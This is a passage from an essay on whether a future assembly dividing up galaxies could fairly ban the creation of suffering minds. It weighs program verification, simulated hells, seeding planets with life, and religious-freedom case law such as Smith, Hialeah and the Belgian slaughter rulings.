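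The theorem still allows a checker that gives correct answers about many programs, as long as there are some it can't decide. Real computers also have limited memory, so each must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, and an inspector could in principle follow it until then. But a single megabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8 million possible states, so this could take far too long to be practical. Running the program for a while to see whether it produces a suffering mind doesn't work as an advance test, because if it does produce one, the test has already created that mind.

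A checker can get around the theorem by approving only the programs it can prove safe and refusing all the others. Linux does this with small programs that users want to load into the core of the operating system. A verifier rejects each program unless it can show that the program will finish and will not touch memory it shouldn't. Some of the rejected programs are harmless, but their authors still have to rewrite them in a form the verifier can check.

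A rule that no program is legal until somebody has proved it safe is an irritation for a programmer, but it changes what freedom means for a community whose whole future runs on computers. People who want cathedrals or choirs might barely notice the rule, while people who want to explore new kinds of mind would need permission to do what they hoped to do with their share. A system that learns is also a problem, because it keeps changing after its approval and could end up outside the approved class.

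A proof that a program can't suffer also depends on how suffering is defined. Proving that a program contains no model of itself, for example, would rule out suffering only if suffering requires such a model, as Metzinger argues. How one community could give such a proof to another is a separate problem in cryptography.

### Three drafts and four cases

The rule could take at least three forms. An outcome ban would forbid causing a mind to suffer severely without its free consent. An architecture ban would forbid combining certain features in one system, perhaps a global workspace, a self-model and states with negative valence. A licensing rule would forbid running a large system unless its design was on an approved register.

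| | Outcome ban | Architecture ban | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with damage signals | Legal if it feels nothing, which may be disputed | Legal if simple, illegal if it has the listed features | Legal after approval |
| Mind that consents to hardship | Legal if the consent is real | Illegal | Legal only if the licence covers the use |
| Accurate war simulation | Illegal if the soldiers are minds | Illegal if the soldiers have the listed features | Illegal until someone gets a design for unfeeling soldiers approved |
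| Punishment simulation | Illegal if the sinners are minds | Illegal unless the sect finds an unlisted design | Illegal |

A mining robot might pull back its arm when a sensor detects damage, but the sensor alone is poor evidence of pain. When Birch and colleagues advised the British government in 2021 on whether crabs and octopuses are sentient, they used eight criteria, and having receptors for harmful stimuli was only one. Others included weighing injury against reward and seeking out painkillers when hurt. A simple robot would pass under all three drafts, although its makers would have to wait for a licence. If engineers improved it until it weighed damage against its other goals and kept a detailed model of itself, the architecture ban could forbid it even if it felt nothing. The outcome ban would let its makers run it if they judged that it felt nothing, though they could be wrong.

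The consenting mind might be a woman who lived on Earth, moved into software, and now wants to spend a simulated winter crossing Antarctica, with real cold and hunger. She can stop whenever she likes. The outcome ban gives the result most people would want. The architecture ban fails badly, because an emulation of a human has every listed feature, so the ban would forbid her to exist. A licence could allow her, but it would have to cover more than her design, because a mind that can feel cold in Antarctica can also feel it in a torture chamber. Only designs that cannot suffer are safe wherever they run, so the office would need to attach conditions to all the others and check that people kept them.

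A historian wants to simulate the first day of the Somme, when more than 19,000 British soldiers were killed, to learn how the attack failed. If she can answer her question by treating each battalion as a single unit, no draft of the rule forbids the simulation. If she needs each soldier to react exactly as he would have in life, the simplest method is to emulate his brain. On Chalmers's argument, the emulated soldier would then feel what the real one felt, so the simulation's accuracy would make it a crime. She might look for a less detailed model that predicts a frightened man's behaviour without reproducing his fear, but no one knows how accurate such a model could be.

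Finally, suppose a sect wants to punish simulated sinners forever. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes suffering that is an unintended consequence of pursuing another goal from suffering that an agent inflicts on purpose. The historian's soldiers would belong to the first kind and the sinners to the second. Both simulations break the outcome ban, and the difference in motive matters mostly because it affects how hard each party would look for gaps in the rule. The historian would be glad of soldiers who feel nothing, but the sect might regard unfeeling sinners as a fraud, so it has a much stronger reason to look. Under the outcome ban, it would deny that its sinners were conscious. Under the architecture ban, it would use a galaxy's worth of computers to search for a design that suffers and isn't on the list. A licence closes both gaps because the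 sect would have to prove its sinners unfeeling before running them.

The licence prevents the most harm but leaves harmless communities with the least of what they wanted. Suppose, with the earlier model's other figures unchanged, that an outcome ban leaves a community nine-tenths of what it wanted but lets through a fifth of the expected harm, while a licence leaves seven-tenths and lets through 2 per cent. At a 10 per cent chance of grave acts, the licence is worth 46 and the outcome ban 30. At 1 per cent, they are worth about 50 and 66. The licence is the better rule when the chance of grave acts is above roughly 5.6 per cent. A licensing office would probably cost more to run than the 20 allowed for in the model.

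Lawmakers could also combine an outcome ban with licensing. The ban would define the offence, and getting a licence would be the usual way to avoid committing it. This would help with the worst failure of licensing, a mistake by the licensing office. If the office approved a design that suffers in some way nobody had thought of, communities everywhere could run billions of copies with a certificate showing they had done nothing wrong. An outcome ban would at least let people challenge the approval when the evidence changed, provided the scheme could withdraw approval from settlements already far away.

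## Value systems whose central aims require suffering

A ban on causing severe suffering without free consent would cost most communities very little, but it would deny a few of them the main thing they wanted a share for. Residual value, r, measures this loss. It depends on how much of what a community values involves the forbidden act (w) and how much of that part the best legal substitute can recover (s). If the community's aims simply add together, then

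r = 1 − w(1 − s)

Cathedral builders need no suffering, so w is 0 and r is 1. A society of historians might get four-tenths of what it values from simulated wars (w = 0.4). If simulations with unfeeling soldiers recover three-quarters of that (s = 0.75), r is 0.9. For a sect that exists to punish sinners, w might be 0.95 and s only 0.05, which leaves r at about 0.1. In the earlier model, a share with r at 0.1 produces 10 units of good, while enforcing the rule subtracts 20, so admitting this sect would not be better than excluding it, even with perfect enforcement.

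But the value of one aim can depend on whether another is met. If the sect thinks that heaven is unjust while the wicked go unpunished, a ban on hell also removes nearly all of heaven's value to the sect, so r falls to nearly 0 even if hell was only a small part of the plan.

### Reasons for building a hell

Beliefs that many people on Earth hold could lead a community to the idea of building a hell. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014), retributivists believe that people who commit serious wrongs deserve to suffer in proportion to what they did. They think it is good in itself for a legitimate punisher to give wrongdoers what they deserve, and that nobody may deliberately punish the innocent or punish the guilty more than they deserve.

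Christians disagree about what happens to the wicked, so a community that wanted to imitate God's justice would need different things depending on which view it held. On the traditional view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the damned suffer consciously and permanently as punishment for sin, and the rule forbids inflicting such suffering. Annihilationists think the damned eventually cease to exist. A community could imitate this by deleting minds painlessly, which a ban on suffering allows, though a ban on killing would not. Others think hell exists to respect the choice of people who don't want to be with God, and imitating this might require only a separate place for such people to live. Universalists think God eventually saves everyone, so they don't need a permanent hell.

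Many believers now join unbelievers in finding the traditional view of hell morally implausible, according to the encyclopedia article *Heaven and Hell, Doctrines of*. Those who still expect God to punish the wicked have little reason to do it themselves. People who stop believing in God's hell but still think the wicked deserve one may be more tempted to punish them.

In Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail* (2010), some civilisations copy people's minds at death and send the copies to virtual hells. One politician defends his society's hell by arguing that fear of it makes people behave well. If the purpose is fear, nobody has to suffer, because the living only need to believe that somebody does. A community could run a convincing hell full of figures that feel nothing. But it would have to keep this secret, and if an inspector certified that the figures felt nothing, the living would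 learn that the hell was no threat to them.

Retributivists can't use this trick, because they want wrongdoers to get what they deserve whether or not anyone is watching. But their premise that deserved punishment is good does not by itself oblige anyone to build a hell, because people have no duty to produce every good thing they can. Someone could believe that a tyrant deserves agony and still refuse to inflict it. The sect would also have to show that it is a legitimate punisher. Rosebury, in *The Intrinsic Good of Justice*, argues that even if we define justice in retributivist terms, a just punishment may still be morally wrong.

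The sect also needs someone guilty to punish. A newly created mind hasn't done anything, and giving it false memories of a murder doesn't make it a murderer. The sect could let its creations do real wrong first, but that would require victims, and a designer who builds people to be cruel deserves much of the blame for their cruelty. Augustine thought that all humans inherit guilt, and that nobody could complain of injustice even if God saved no one (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Heaven and Hell in Christian Thought*). A sect could claim that simulated humans inherit this guilt too, but it would have to explain how guilt passes to a program.

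Punishing people who did wrong on Earth avoids part of this problem. But only around a hundred billion humans have ever lived, so a hell for the worst of them would need only a very small part of a galaxy. Most of the people who did wrong are also dead, and a tyrant reconstructed from letters and photographs might be a new person who resembles the original but is innocent of his crimes.

How much a retributivist loses under the rule therefore depends on what they want. Someone who wants no wrong to go unpunished would be satisfied with a galaxy in which nobody did serious wrong, so their r could be close to 1 if the community became good at preventing crime. For someone who wants as many punished sinners as possible, r is close to 0, because that aim requires people to keep sinning. Ordinary retributivism gives little support to this second aim, since it doesn't recommend producing criminals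 in order to punish them.

### Substitutes for torment

If the sect still wants its hell, the easiest substitute to build is one filled with figures that scream convincingly but feel nothing. This might suit a community that values hell as a picture or a warning, as medieval churches did when they had it painted on their walls. It gives a retributivist nothing, because punishment is supposed to be a burden and an unfeeling figure can't bear one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* contrasts punishment with taxation on this point. Taxes burden many people, but a government would gladly pay for public goods without burdening anyone if it could.

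The sect could instead exclude wrongdoers from its paradise and let them live comfortably somewhere else. Retributivists disagree about whether wrongdoers deserve pain or the loss of something good. Comfortable exile counts as punishment only on the second view, much as a fine punishes people without hurting them physically. It could also last as long as the sect liked. But if an exile understood what he had lost, his grief might be severe enough to break the rule, and if he never found out, the sect might feel that he had escaped punishment.

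A limited punishment fits retributivism better than an endless one, because retributivists oppose excessive punishment. Defenders of eternal hell have argued, at least since the medieval theologian Anselm, that a sin against an infinitely great God is infinitely serious. But even without rules limiting punishment, no community could punish anyone forever, because its share contains a finite amount of usable energy.

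The sect therefore loses the difference between a very long torment and whatever the rule allows. If it could otherwise keep a sinner in agony for a trillion years, ten years in an ordinary prison would give it almost nothing by comparison. A community that believed in something like purgatory, where souls suffer for a time before entering heaven, would lose less, though it would still have to keep the suffering mild.

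None of these substitutes helps a sadist who insists on real victims.

### Wild worlds

People who love nature might cause suffering on a vast scale without wanting any of it. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret considers a superintelligent AI that carries out what humans would want after long reflection but gives animals no say of their own. He warns that some people's wish to spread life, or simply to enjoy natural landscapes, could lead such an AI to spread wild-animal suffering through the universe.

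Some people already want to spread life. The chemist Mautner, in *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space*, argues that humans share with every other living thing the purpose of keeping life going. He proposes a "panbiotic ethics" of seeking as much life as possible in every habitable place, measured in kilogram-years, the mass of living matter multiplied by how long it lasts. He would begin by sending microbes to other solar systems, perhaps with plant spores and the dormant cysts of microscopic animals to give evolution a head start. Seeding a few hundred systems would still leave hundreds of billions of stars untouched for scientists to study.

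A kilogram of bacteria is worth as much as a kilogram of antelope if value is counted in kilogram-years. Animals use up most of their food just to stay alive, so a galaxy without them could probably hold more living matter. A strict follower of this measure would have an r close to 1, and might even do better without animals. But Mautner doesn't follow it strictly. He says we may wish to maximise conscious life, and hopes that some seeded worlds will produce civilisations of their own.

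Other people value nature because nobody made it. *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* (Sivula 2022) describes two philosophers with related views. Holmes Rolston argued that even a lifeless planet such as Jupiter has an integrity that deserves respect. Robert Elliot doubted that engineers could restore the value of a natural place once people had damaged it. Someone who agreed with both might think that seeding a planet destroys something natural to make something artificial, so a ban on seeding would not require them to give up anything they value.

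Sivula is not convinced that origins matter this much. If scientists found that an alien civilisation had seeded the early Earth, it would be surprising to conclude that our forests and oceans were worth less. Perhaps a place is wild because nobody controls it now. On that view, a seeded planet could become truly wild, and people who want planets full of animals living and dying without a keeper would lose the most under the rule.

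Those animals would probably have hard lives. Sivula notes that a bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs in a season and that only a handful of the young reach adulthood. In a stable population, each pair leaves on average two offspring that survive to breed, so nearly all the others must die young. Many die before they can feel anything, but many of the rest starve, fall ill or get eaten. Writers such as Oscar Horta conclude that most wild animals' lives contain little more than suffering.

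Critics think this picture is too bleak. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a draft paper that opposes seeding, cites work by Mikkelson, by Browning and Veit, and by York that offers some support for the view that nature contains more pleasure than suffering. Much depends on how we compare the two, and in particular on whether one turtle's pleasure in eating can make up for the painful early deaths of most of her siblings. The draft argues that the evidence that pleasure outweighs suffering is weak and supports uncertainty at best.

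A conduct rule can be applied without settling this dispute, because it forbids severe suffering even when greater pleasures accompany it, and both sides agree that animals sometimes starve and burn. But if the critics are right, the ban also prevents a great deal of happiness, and an assembly might regret that loss even when the community does not.

In *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, O'Brien (2021) argues that natural selection makes suffering common on Earth, so we should expect it on planets seeded with life too. Evolution favours scarcity and conflict, which both tend to cause suffering. The draft paper adds that pain may itself be useful, because it teaches animals to avoid injury and predators, and some evidence suggests that punishment changes behaviour more effectively than reward. Both arguments rely on Earth alone, the only living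 planet anyone has studied. Sivula acknowledges that suffering on Earth may be an unlucky anomaly.

O'Brien also argues that people who create sentient beings have duties to them, as parents have duties to their children, and that someone who fires a capsule of microbes at a distant star cannot look after whatever evolves there. This objection doesn't require adding up pleasure and pain.

### Leaving a biosphere alone and starting one

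The ban on causing severe suffering does not obviously require anyone to clear the wildlife from an existing planet, because a community that leaves a forest alone is not causing the hunger in it. A community does cause hunger if it builds a new forest and stocks it with animals.

Some people reject this distinction, arguing that if life in the wild is too awful to create, it must also be too awful to leave alone, and we should euthanise every wild animal on Earth. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* calls this the logger argument and replies that it is wrong to conceive a child while planning to abandon it, but this doesn't mean we should kill orphans. Existing animals mostly try to stay alive, and killing them might make people more callous, which are reasons to spare them but not to create more.

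A strict negative utilitarian might reject the distinction, because a starving fawn suffers just as much whether or not someone built its forest. The conduct rule can still use it, because the rule lists forbidden acts and is not meant to remove all suffering. The rule would also allow a community to ignore suffering on a planet that already had alien animals, rather than send one of the "cosmic rescue missions" that the philosopher David Pearce has imagined.

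Some cases are harder to classify, such as a community that receives an existing biosphere and doubles its size, or one that moves a herd of deer to an empty valley where they will breed. Forbidding all breeding would in effect require ending the biosphere, but allowing any growth from existing stock would let people fill a galaxy with wildlife by moving a few deer at a time. One solution is to let wildlife continue on the planets where it already lives and forbid carrying it to others.

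The ban is even harder to apply to seeding planets with microbes. Gottlieb (2023) argues in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* that only beings capable of conscious experience can be better or worse off. This probably excludes microbes, so the launch itself probably creates no being that can suffer. On Earth, animals appeared roughly three billion years after the first microbes. Anyone who read the ban as covering only immediate effects could therefore send microbes everywhere.

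Soryl and Sandberg discuss genetic changes that could shorten that delay by speeding up evolution on a new planet about a thousandfold, so animals might appear after about three million years instead of three billion. The senders would still be long gone, so the ban would have to cover any result they could reasonably predict, however distant. O'Brien's argument suggests that suffering is one such result. The drafters would also need a rule about accidents, since Moret points out that microbes on a badly cleaned spacecraft could start the same process.

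A planet of plants and microbes could be a good substitute for people who value greenery, but not for people who value wildness. Evolution would continue there and animals might eventually appear, so somebody would have to watch for them and intervene, perhaps for billions of years. A planet managed this way would no longer be wild, even if it looked perfect. Engineering animals that can't feel severe pain has the same problem, because natural selection could bring the pain back unless somebody kept removing it.

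A temporary ban gives up far less. *To seed or not to seed* (Soryl and Sandberg, 2025) proposes a moratorium on seeding until people can predict its long-term results and decide what would be right. Centauri Dreams, a site about interstellar exploration, reports the paper's estimate that the expansion of the universe puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach each year, along with roughly a billion potentially habitable planets.

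A loss of a billion planets a year is small compared with the billions of galaxies still within reach. A thousand-year moratorium would lose 3,000 of those galaxies, at most a few millionths of the total. Even someone who wanted to seed every planet would keep almost all of what they hoped for, provided that the moratorium ended. But people who start a biosphere may never be able to undo it.

The main reason Sivula gives for seeding early is that humanity could destroy itself while waiting. Earth will stay habitable for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, but nobody would be left to send the capsules. He still concludes that people should wait until they know more about the risk of suffering. The risk of extinction is also a weaker reason to hurry once an assembly is dividing up galaxies, because by then civilisation may have spread too widely for one disaster to end it.

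### Whether a substitute keeps the value

Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) is about what happens when someone else designs the substitute. Humans meet the Babyeaters, an alien species that has far more young than could survive and eats most of them. The young are conscious and die slowly. Eating one's children became the Babyeaters' idea of goodness, rather than a regrettable necessity, because early in their history parents who secretly spared their own young threatened the whole group.

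A more powerful species, the Superhappies, has abolished its own pain and wants to end everyone else's. It proposes that the Babyeaters eat their young before the young can feel anything. The Superhappies and the humans would start eating unfeeling young too, and the humans would also have to give up pain. The Superhappies are willing to impose these changes by force.

Whether this preserves what the Babyeaters value depends on why they value eating their young. If they care about the act itself, they lose nothing and gain two species that join in. But if they care about the sacrifice, eating something that never felt anything may be a poor imitation of it.

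The Superhappies could remove any remaining regret by altering the Babyeaters' minds. The Babyeaters would then be perfectly satisfied, and r would be 1 by their new values. But the same method would work on anybody. An assembly could alter the sect until it wanted only choirs, then report that the rule had caused the sect no loss. So r is meaningful only if it measures the loss by the values that members held before anyone altered them.

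People also change their values without anybody altering their brains. Judaism changed in this way after 70 CE, when the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem, where priests had sacrificed animals. Rabbis taught that prayer could take the place of the offerings. Orthodox prayers still ask God to restore the Temple service, but Reform Jews dropped the hope for sacrifice in the nineteenth century. For many Orthodox Jews, prayer therefore stands in for something still missing, while a Reform Jew might say that the purpose was always worship and that prayer serves it better.

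One test of a substitute is whether the community would go back to the original if the ban ended. Nature lovers who would then bring in wolves have accepted a compromise, and what they value is still only partly satisfied. If they wouldn't bother, either they never needed the wolves or their values have changed. The test doesn't distinguish between these, and their own account may not help much, because people who stand to gain a galaxy have a strong reason to persuade themselves that they never cared about what they had to give up.

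### Compensation

If a community achieves its aims in proportion to its resources, the assembly could make up for a low r by giving the community more space. A community with an r of 0.5 would do as well with two galaxies under the rule as with one galaxy and no rule. This could work for people who want forests and would accept them without animals.

Compensation in territory works badly for the sect, because the community that needs the most compensation is also the one that other people would least like to have more territory. With r at 0.1, the sect would need ten galaxies, where it could do ten times as much harm. In the earlier model, the good done by its share would rise from 10 to 100, but the harm would be 500 if the sect has an even chance of committing grave acts and 5 per cent of the expected harm escapes enforcement.

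Compensating these groups with something other than space is safer. A retributivist sect that hates unpunished wrongs could accept help with preventing wrongs, since a prevented crime can't go unpunished. Other communities might agree to extradite murderers, or pay for better policing in the sect's galaxy. The sect may find this easier to accept than money for giving up a sacred duty, because it would get more of the justice it cares about.

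Compensation can also be part of a wider bargain. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, puts the chance that space settlement would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70 per cent, leaving aside any effects of compromise. He still thinks people who want to reduce suffering should not fight settlement, because they would probably lose. He would rather let others spread into space in exchange for limits on suffering, and mentions spreading wildlife and running simulations that suffer as matters to negotiate. A community that wanted both cities and savannahs could give up the savannahs in return for support for the cities.

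None of this helps a community that wants only real agony, because its r is 0 however many galaxies it receives. But few groups are so uniform. A sect whose official purpose is to maintain its hell may include people who joined for the music or because their parents belonged. The assembly could offer shares to members separately, and those with other aims might accept the rule and leave the others behind.

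## Neutral rules that fall on one community

A sect that exists to punish simulated sinners could say that its offered share of the future is a sham. The ban on creating suffering minds applies to everyone, but if hardly anyone else wants to do what it forbids, the assembly has excluded the sect without admitting it.

The best-known version of this complaint comes from Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court, who wrote in 1993 that "a tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews." Few other people wear the skullcap, so a legislature that taxed it could not credibly claim to be taxing hats. But Scalia was rejecting a complaint of this kind. In *Bray v. Alexandria Women's Health Clinic*, abortion clinics argued that the protesters who blocked their doors were conspiring against women. Scalia answered that a court may presume hostility to a group when it is irrational to dislike the activity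 under attack, but that people oppose abortion for reasons unconnected with disliking women. People also oppose torture for reasons unconnected with disliking the sect, so the sect would need more evidence of hostility than the fact that the rule affects it most.

### Belief and action

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the free exercise of religion. In *Reynolds v. United States* (1879), the Supreme Court considered whether that protection covers a crime committed out of religious duty. George Reynolds, a Mormon in Utah Territory, had married a second wife, which a federal law of 1862 made illegal. According to the opinion, reprinted in Oregon State University's *Religious Freedoms*, he proved at trial that his church taught polygamy as a duty of its male members, "circumstances permitting", and that men who refused expected damnation. The Court upheld his conviction. Chief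 Justice Morrison Waite held that a government may regulate actions but not beliefs, and asked whether it would have to allow a human sacrifice if someone believed in the practice.

A conduct rule relies on the distinction between belief and action. A sect may believe and preach that sinners deserve torment, but it may not torment them. The freedom to believe and preach is worth much less to people whose beliefs require the forbidden act than to people who only hold an opinion about it.

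Lawmakers also went beyond regulating actions. Polygamous marriages were difficult to prove, and in the 1880s Idaho Territory made voters swear that they did not belong to any organisation that taught polygamy. Even Mormons who did not practise polygamy lost the vote. The Supreme Court upheld the oath in *Davis v. Beason* (1890), eleven years after Waite had written that the law could not govern beliefs. An assembly that had trouble detecting suffering minds would be similarly tempted to refuse a share to anyone who believed in hell, which would be value screening.

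### Peyote, sacrifice and foster care

For a time the Court gave believers more protection than Reynolds got. In *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963), it ruled that South Carolina needed a compelling reason to deny unemployment benefits to a Seventh-day Adventist who refused to work on Saturdays. Lawyers call this test strict scrutiny, and few laws pass it.

The Supreme Court stopped applying that test to most laws in *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990). According to the case's official summary, a private drug rehabilitation organisation had fired two men for taking peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, as a sacrament. Oregon then denied them unemployment benefits. Scalia wrote for the majority that religious belief does not excuse anyone from obeying a neutral law of general applicability. Such a law does not single out a belief and applies to everyone, though it may burden some people far more than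 others.

The New Republic's *Will the Supreme Court Forsake Antonin Scalia's Warning?* quotes Scalia's argument that a society that let believers exempt themselves from laws would be "courting anarchy", and that the danger would grow with the number of religions in it. He also objected that judges would have to weigh the importance of each law against the centrality of each belief. He accepted that uncommon practices would suffer, because their followers would have to win exemptions from legislatures.

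Common religious practices have fared better under neutral rules. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, it exempted sacramental wine, as Justice Harry Blackmun pointed out in his dissent. Congress did protect ceremonial peyote use in 1994, so a small religion can sometimes persuade a legislature, but a sect that nearly every other community finds abhorrent probably could not.

Three years after *Smith*, the Court ruled on a set of laws that failed the test. In 1987 a church of Santería, a religion with West African roots that developed in Cuba, announced that it would open in Hialeah, Florida. Its rites include sacrificing chickens and goats. The city council held an emergency session and went on to ban the ritual killing of animals when food was not the main purpose. Slaughterhouses, kosher butchers, hunters, anglers and pest exterminators could carry on as before. In *Church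 of the Lukumi Babalu Aye v. Hialeah* (1993), all nine justices voted to strike the ordinances down. The city said it wanted to prevent cruelty and protect public health, but the ordinances restricted almost no one who killed animals except the church.

Under *Tandon v. Newsom* (2021), exemptions can stop a rule from counting as neutral even without signs of hostility to religion. During the Covid-19 pandemic, California limited gatherings in private homes to three households, which prevented some prayer meetings and Bible classes. Secular gatherings at home faced the same limit, but shops, hair salons and cinemas could bring more households together. By five votes to four, the Court held that a rule is not neutral and generally applicable if it treats any comparable secular activity better than religious exercise. Activities are comparable if they pose similar risks to the interest the government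 is protecting, regardless of why people do them. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that California had treated all home gatherings alike and did not have to treat homes like hardware stores.

In *Fulton v. City of Philadelphia*, two months later, the power to grant an exemption was enough. Philadelphia had stopped referring children to a Catholic foster care agency that would not work with same-sex couples, though the agency said no same-sex couple had ever approached it. Chief Justice John Roberts relied heavily on the city's ability to grant an exemption and its refusal to do so, according to The New Republic's *The Supreme Court Delivers a Twist Ending on LGBTQ Discrimination*. The same power would let an assembly waive the ban for communities it trusts, and so judge communities by their values while claiming to enforce a conduct rule.

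### Whether *Smith* still stands

The Court has kept narrowing *Smith* without overruling it. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), Maryland parents wanted to withdraw their young children from lessons on gender and sexuality that contradicted their beliefs. They won 6–3, partly because the schools already let children miss other subjects, as the National Law Review's *Religious Liberty at the Supreme Court* (2026) explains. The Court applied strict scrutiny to government action that substantially interferes with a child's religious upbringing, whether or not the policy was neutral and general, according to ReligiousLiberty.TV's *2026 Report on Religious Freedom* (2026).

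Another case, still undecided in early December 2026, resembles conditional inclusion more closely. Colorado pays for up to 15 hours of preschool a week for every four-year-old, at any public or private school that agrees to admit children regardless of, among other things, their parents' sexual orientation. The Archdiocese of Denver wants its preschools to receive the money while admitting only families who support Catholic teaching. In April, the Supreme Court agreed in *St. Mary Catholic Parish v. Roy* (2026) to consider two questions about when *Smith* applies, but not a third, whether to overrule it.

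Colorado's lawyer told the justices in November that the state welcomes religious schools on the same terms as everyone else. Justice Samuel Alito answered that the requirement had a very severe impact on certain religions and that everybody could have anticipated this (Walsh, 2026, *Can This Religious Preschool Exclude LGBTQ Families and Still Get State Funding?*). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the schools were asking for "a special rule". More than forty faith-based providers joined in the first year, including six Catholic Charities preschools, so the requirement doesn't keep out every Catholic school.

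The preferences Colorado lets schools apply may hurt its case more than the condition itself. Schools can give priority to children whose parents will be more involved. According to Dunn's *More First Amendment Folly in Colorado*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh said that this "almost inherently discriminates against single-parent families". Colorado says that no such preference can override its non-discrimination rule.

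The law professor Eric Segall argues in *Faith Based Discrimination is Still Discrimination* (2026) that Colorado may attach the condition to its taxpayer-funded grants, even though it could not force a private religious school that uses its own money to change its admissions. An assembly might make the same argument about galaxies, since the sect remains free to believe and preach whatever it likes. But St. Mary can still run its school without the grant, although the Catholic preschools say their enrolment has fallen by about a fifth. A community refused a share of space, by contrast, may have nowhere else to go.

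Walsh expects a decision by June 2027 and thought most of the justices leaned towards the schools. Elsewhere, courts still apply the old rule. In 2026 a federal appeals court used it against a Korean spa that admitted only "biological women", according to Mondaq's *Religious Institutions Update* (2026). On 3 December the Supreme Court turned down an emergency request from a Maine father who wanted a religious exemption from school vaccine rules. NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026) reports that he had pointed out that the state excuses some children on medical grounds.

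In 2021, Alito, Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch called for overruling *Smith*. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court to Hear Colorado Catholic Preschool Funding Fight* describes Justice Amy Coney Barrett as open to reconsidering the decision, while a writer at The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) suspects she thinks it correct enough to keep.

### Animals and believers in Belgium

Alito warned in his Supreme Court concurrence in *Fulton* that a neutral rule such as a strict ban on head coverings in court would satisfy *Smith*, even though it would keep out Orthodox Jewish men, Sikh men and many Muslim women. He also gave the example of a requirement to stun every animal before slaughter, which was already law in parts of Europe.

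Jewish law requires an animal to be healthy and uninjured when the butcher cuts its throat, and Orthodox authorities generally hold that stunning injures it. Some Muslim authorities accept stunning that the animal could recover from, and others don't. In 2017 the Belgian region of Flanders passed a decree that required stunning for all slaughter but let religious butchers use a reversible method. Jewish and Muslim organisations challenged it, pointing out that hunters and anglers could still kill conscious animals.

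The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2020 that EU law allowed such a decree. It accepted that the decree limited religious freedom, but said that the limit affected only one aspect of the ritual and that believers could still buy meat from places without the requirement. On hunting and fishing, the judges reasoned that nobody can hunt an already stunned animal. They added that killing at cultural and sporting events produces very little meat.

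The argument about hunting is weak because it excuses a practice for being unable to comply, and an Orthodox butcher could say the same. The answer about other sources of meat is better, since Belgian believers could turn to Brussels, which had no such ban. But it would not carry over to a universal ban on suffering minds, which would leave the affected community without an alternative. A universal ban would prevent more suffering than a regional one, but it would also burden that community more.

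In February 2024 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously upheld the Flemish decree and a similar one from Wallonia. Animal welfare is not among the purposes for which the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to limit religious practice, but the judges treated it as part of "public morals", which is. They also gave weight to the long consultation before the decrees and to the effort to find an alternative in reversible stunning. But public morals can mean whatever most people currently find shocking, and a majority can be shocked by a small group's treatment of animals while barely noticing its own.

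### Aim and effect

The Belgian decrees could be neutral in aim but not in effect. A law is neutral in aim if lawmakers don't intend it to help or hinder any particular way of life, and neutral in effect if every way of life remains equally easy to pursue. John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that no government can achieve neutrality of effect, because even fair institutions will help some ways of life to flourish and cause others to fade.

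Brian Barry thought it was a mistake even to want neutrality of effect. In *Culture and Equality* (2001), he observed that nearly every law burdens some people more than others. Speed limits matter only to people who like driving fast, and nobody thinks they are unfair for that reason. He argued that the reasons for a law restricting a religious practice are usually either strong enough to bind everybody or too weak to justify having the law at all. If animals suffer badly when slaughtered without stunning, everyone should stun them. He added that neither Judaism nor Islam obliges anyone to eat meat.

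Barry holds that a person whose beliefs forbid an option still has the opportunity to take it. Bhikhu Parekh replied that opportunities depend partly on who someone is, so a job that requires a bare head isn't really open to a devout Sikh. Multiculturalists such as Will Kymlicka add that majorities write laws around their own habits. Christians, for example, rarely need an exemption to worship on Sundays because most offices already close then.

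Quebec's ban on religious symbols for teachers, police officers and some other public employees illustrates these critics' concern. It covers crosses as well as headscarves, turbans and skullcaps, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Canada’s Supreme Court largely upholds Quebec ban on religious symbols* (2026). But most Christians can leave a cross at home without breaking a religious duty, while many Sikhs cannot do the same with a turban.

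Barry's choice between binding everybody and repealing the law also overlooks that a law may work well even if a few people don't follow it. Britain has let turbaned Sikhs ride motorcycles without helmets since 1976, and the rider bears most of the added risk. A vaccine rule can still work with a few exemptions if enough other people are immune to stop an outbreak. A ban on tormenting minds is different because each mind has its own experience. If a sect torments a billion of them, they suffer just as much even if every other community keeps the rule. Barry's argument is therefore much stronger for this ban than for the helmet law.

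### Four questions for a suspicious rule

These cases suggest four ways to check whether a conduct rule is a disguised exclusion.

1. Does the rule reach the same act done for other reasons?
2. Do its authors exempt their own comparable harms?
3. Would the rule exist if nobody held the burdened values?
4. How much residual value is left?

Hialeah's ban failed the test of whether a rule also covers people who do the same thing for other reasons, because a resident could kill a chicken for dinner but not as a religious sacrifice. A ban on making minds suffer should apply equally to a company that torments digital workers to make them faster and a sect that torments sinners. The motive may affect the punishment, but it shouldn't decide whether the act is legal.

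Asking what each exemption is for helps show whether a rule's drafters have exempted themselves. Maine excuses children whom a vaccine might harm, which serves the vaccine rule's own aim of protecting health. Similarly, an assembly could allow painful surgery on a mind that would otherwise suffer more. An exemption for a profitable form of cruelty would serve no such purpose. Drafters can also hide an exemption in a definition. If they defined a suffering mind as a piece of software, the rule would exempt farms without mentioning them.

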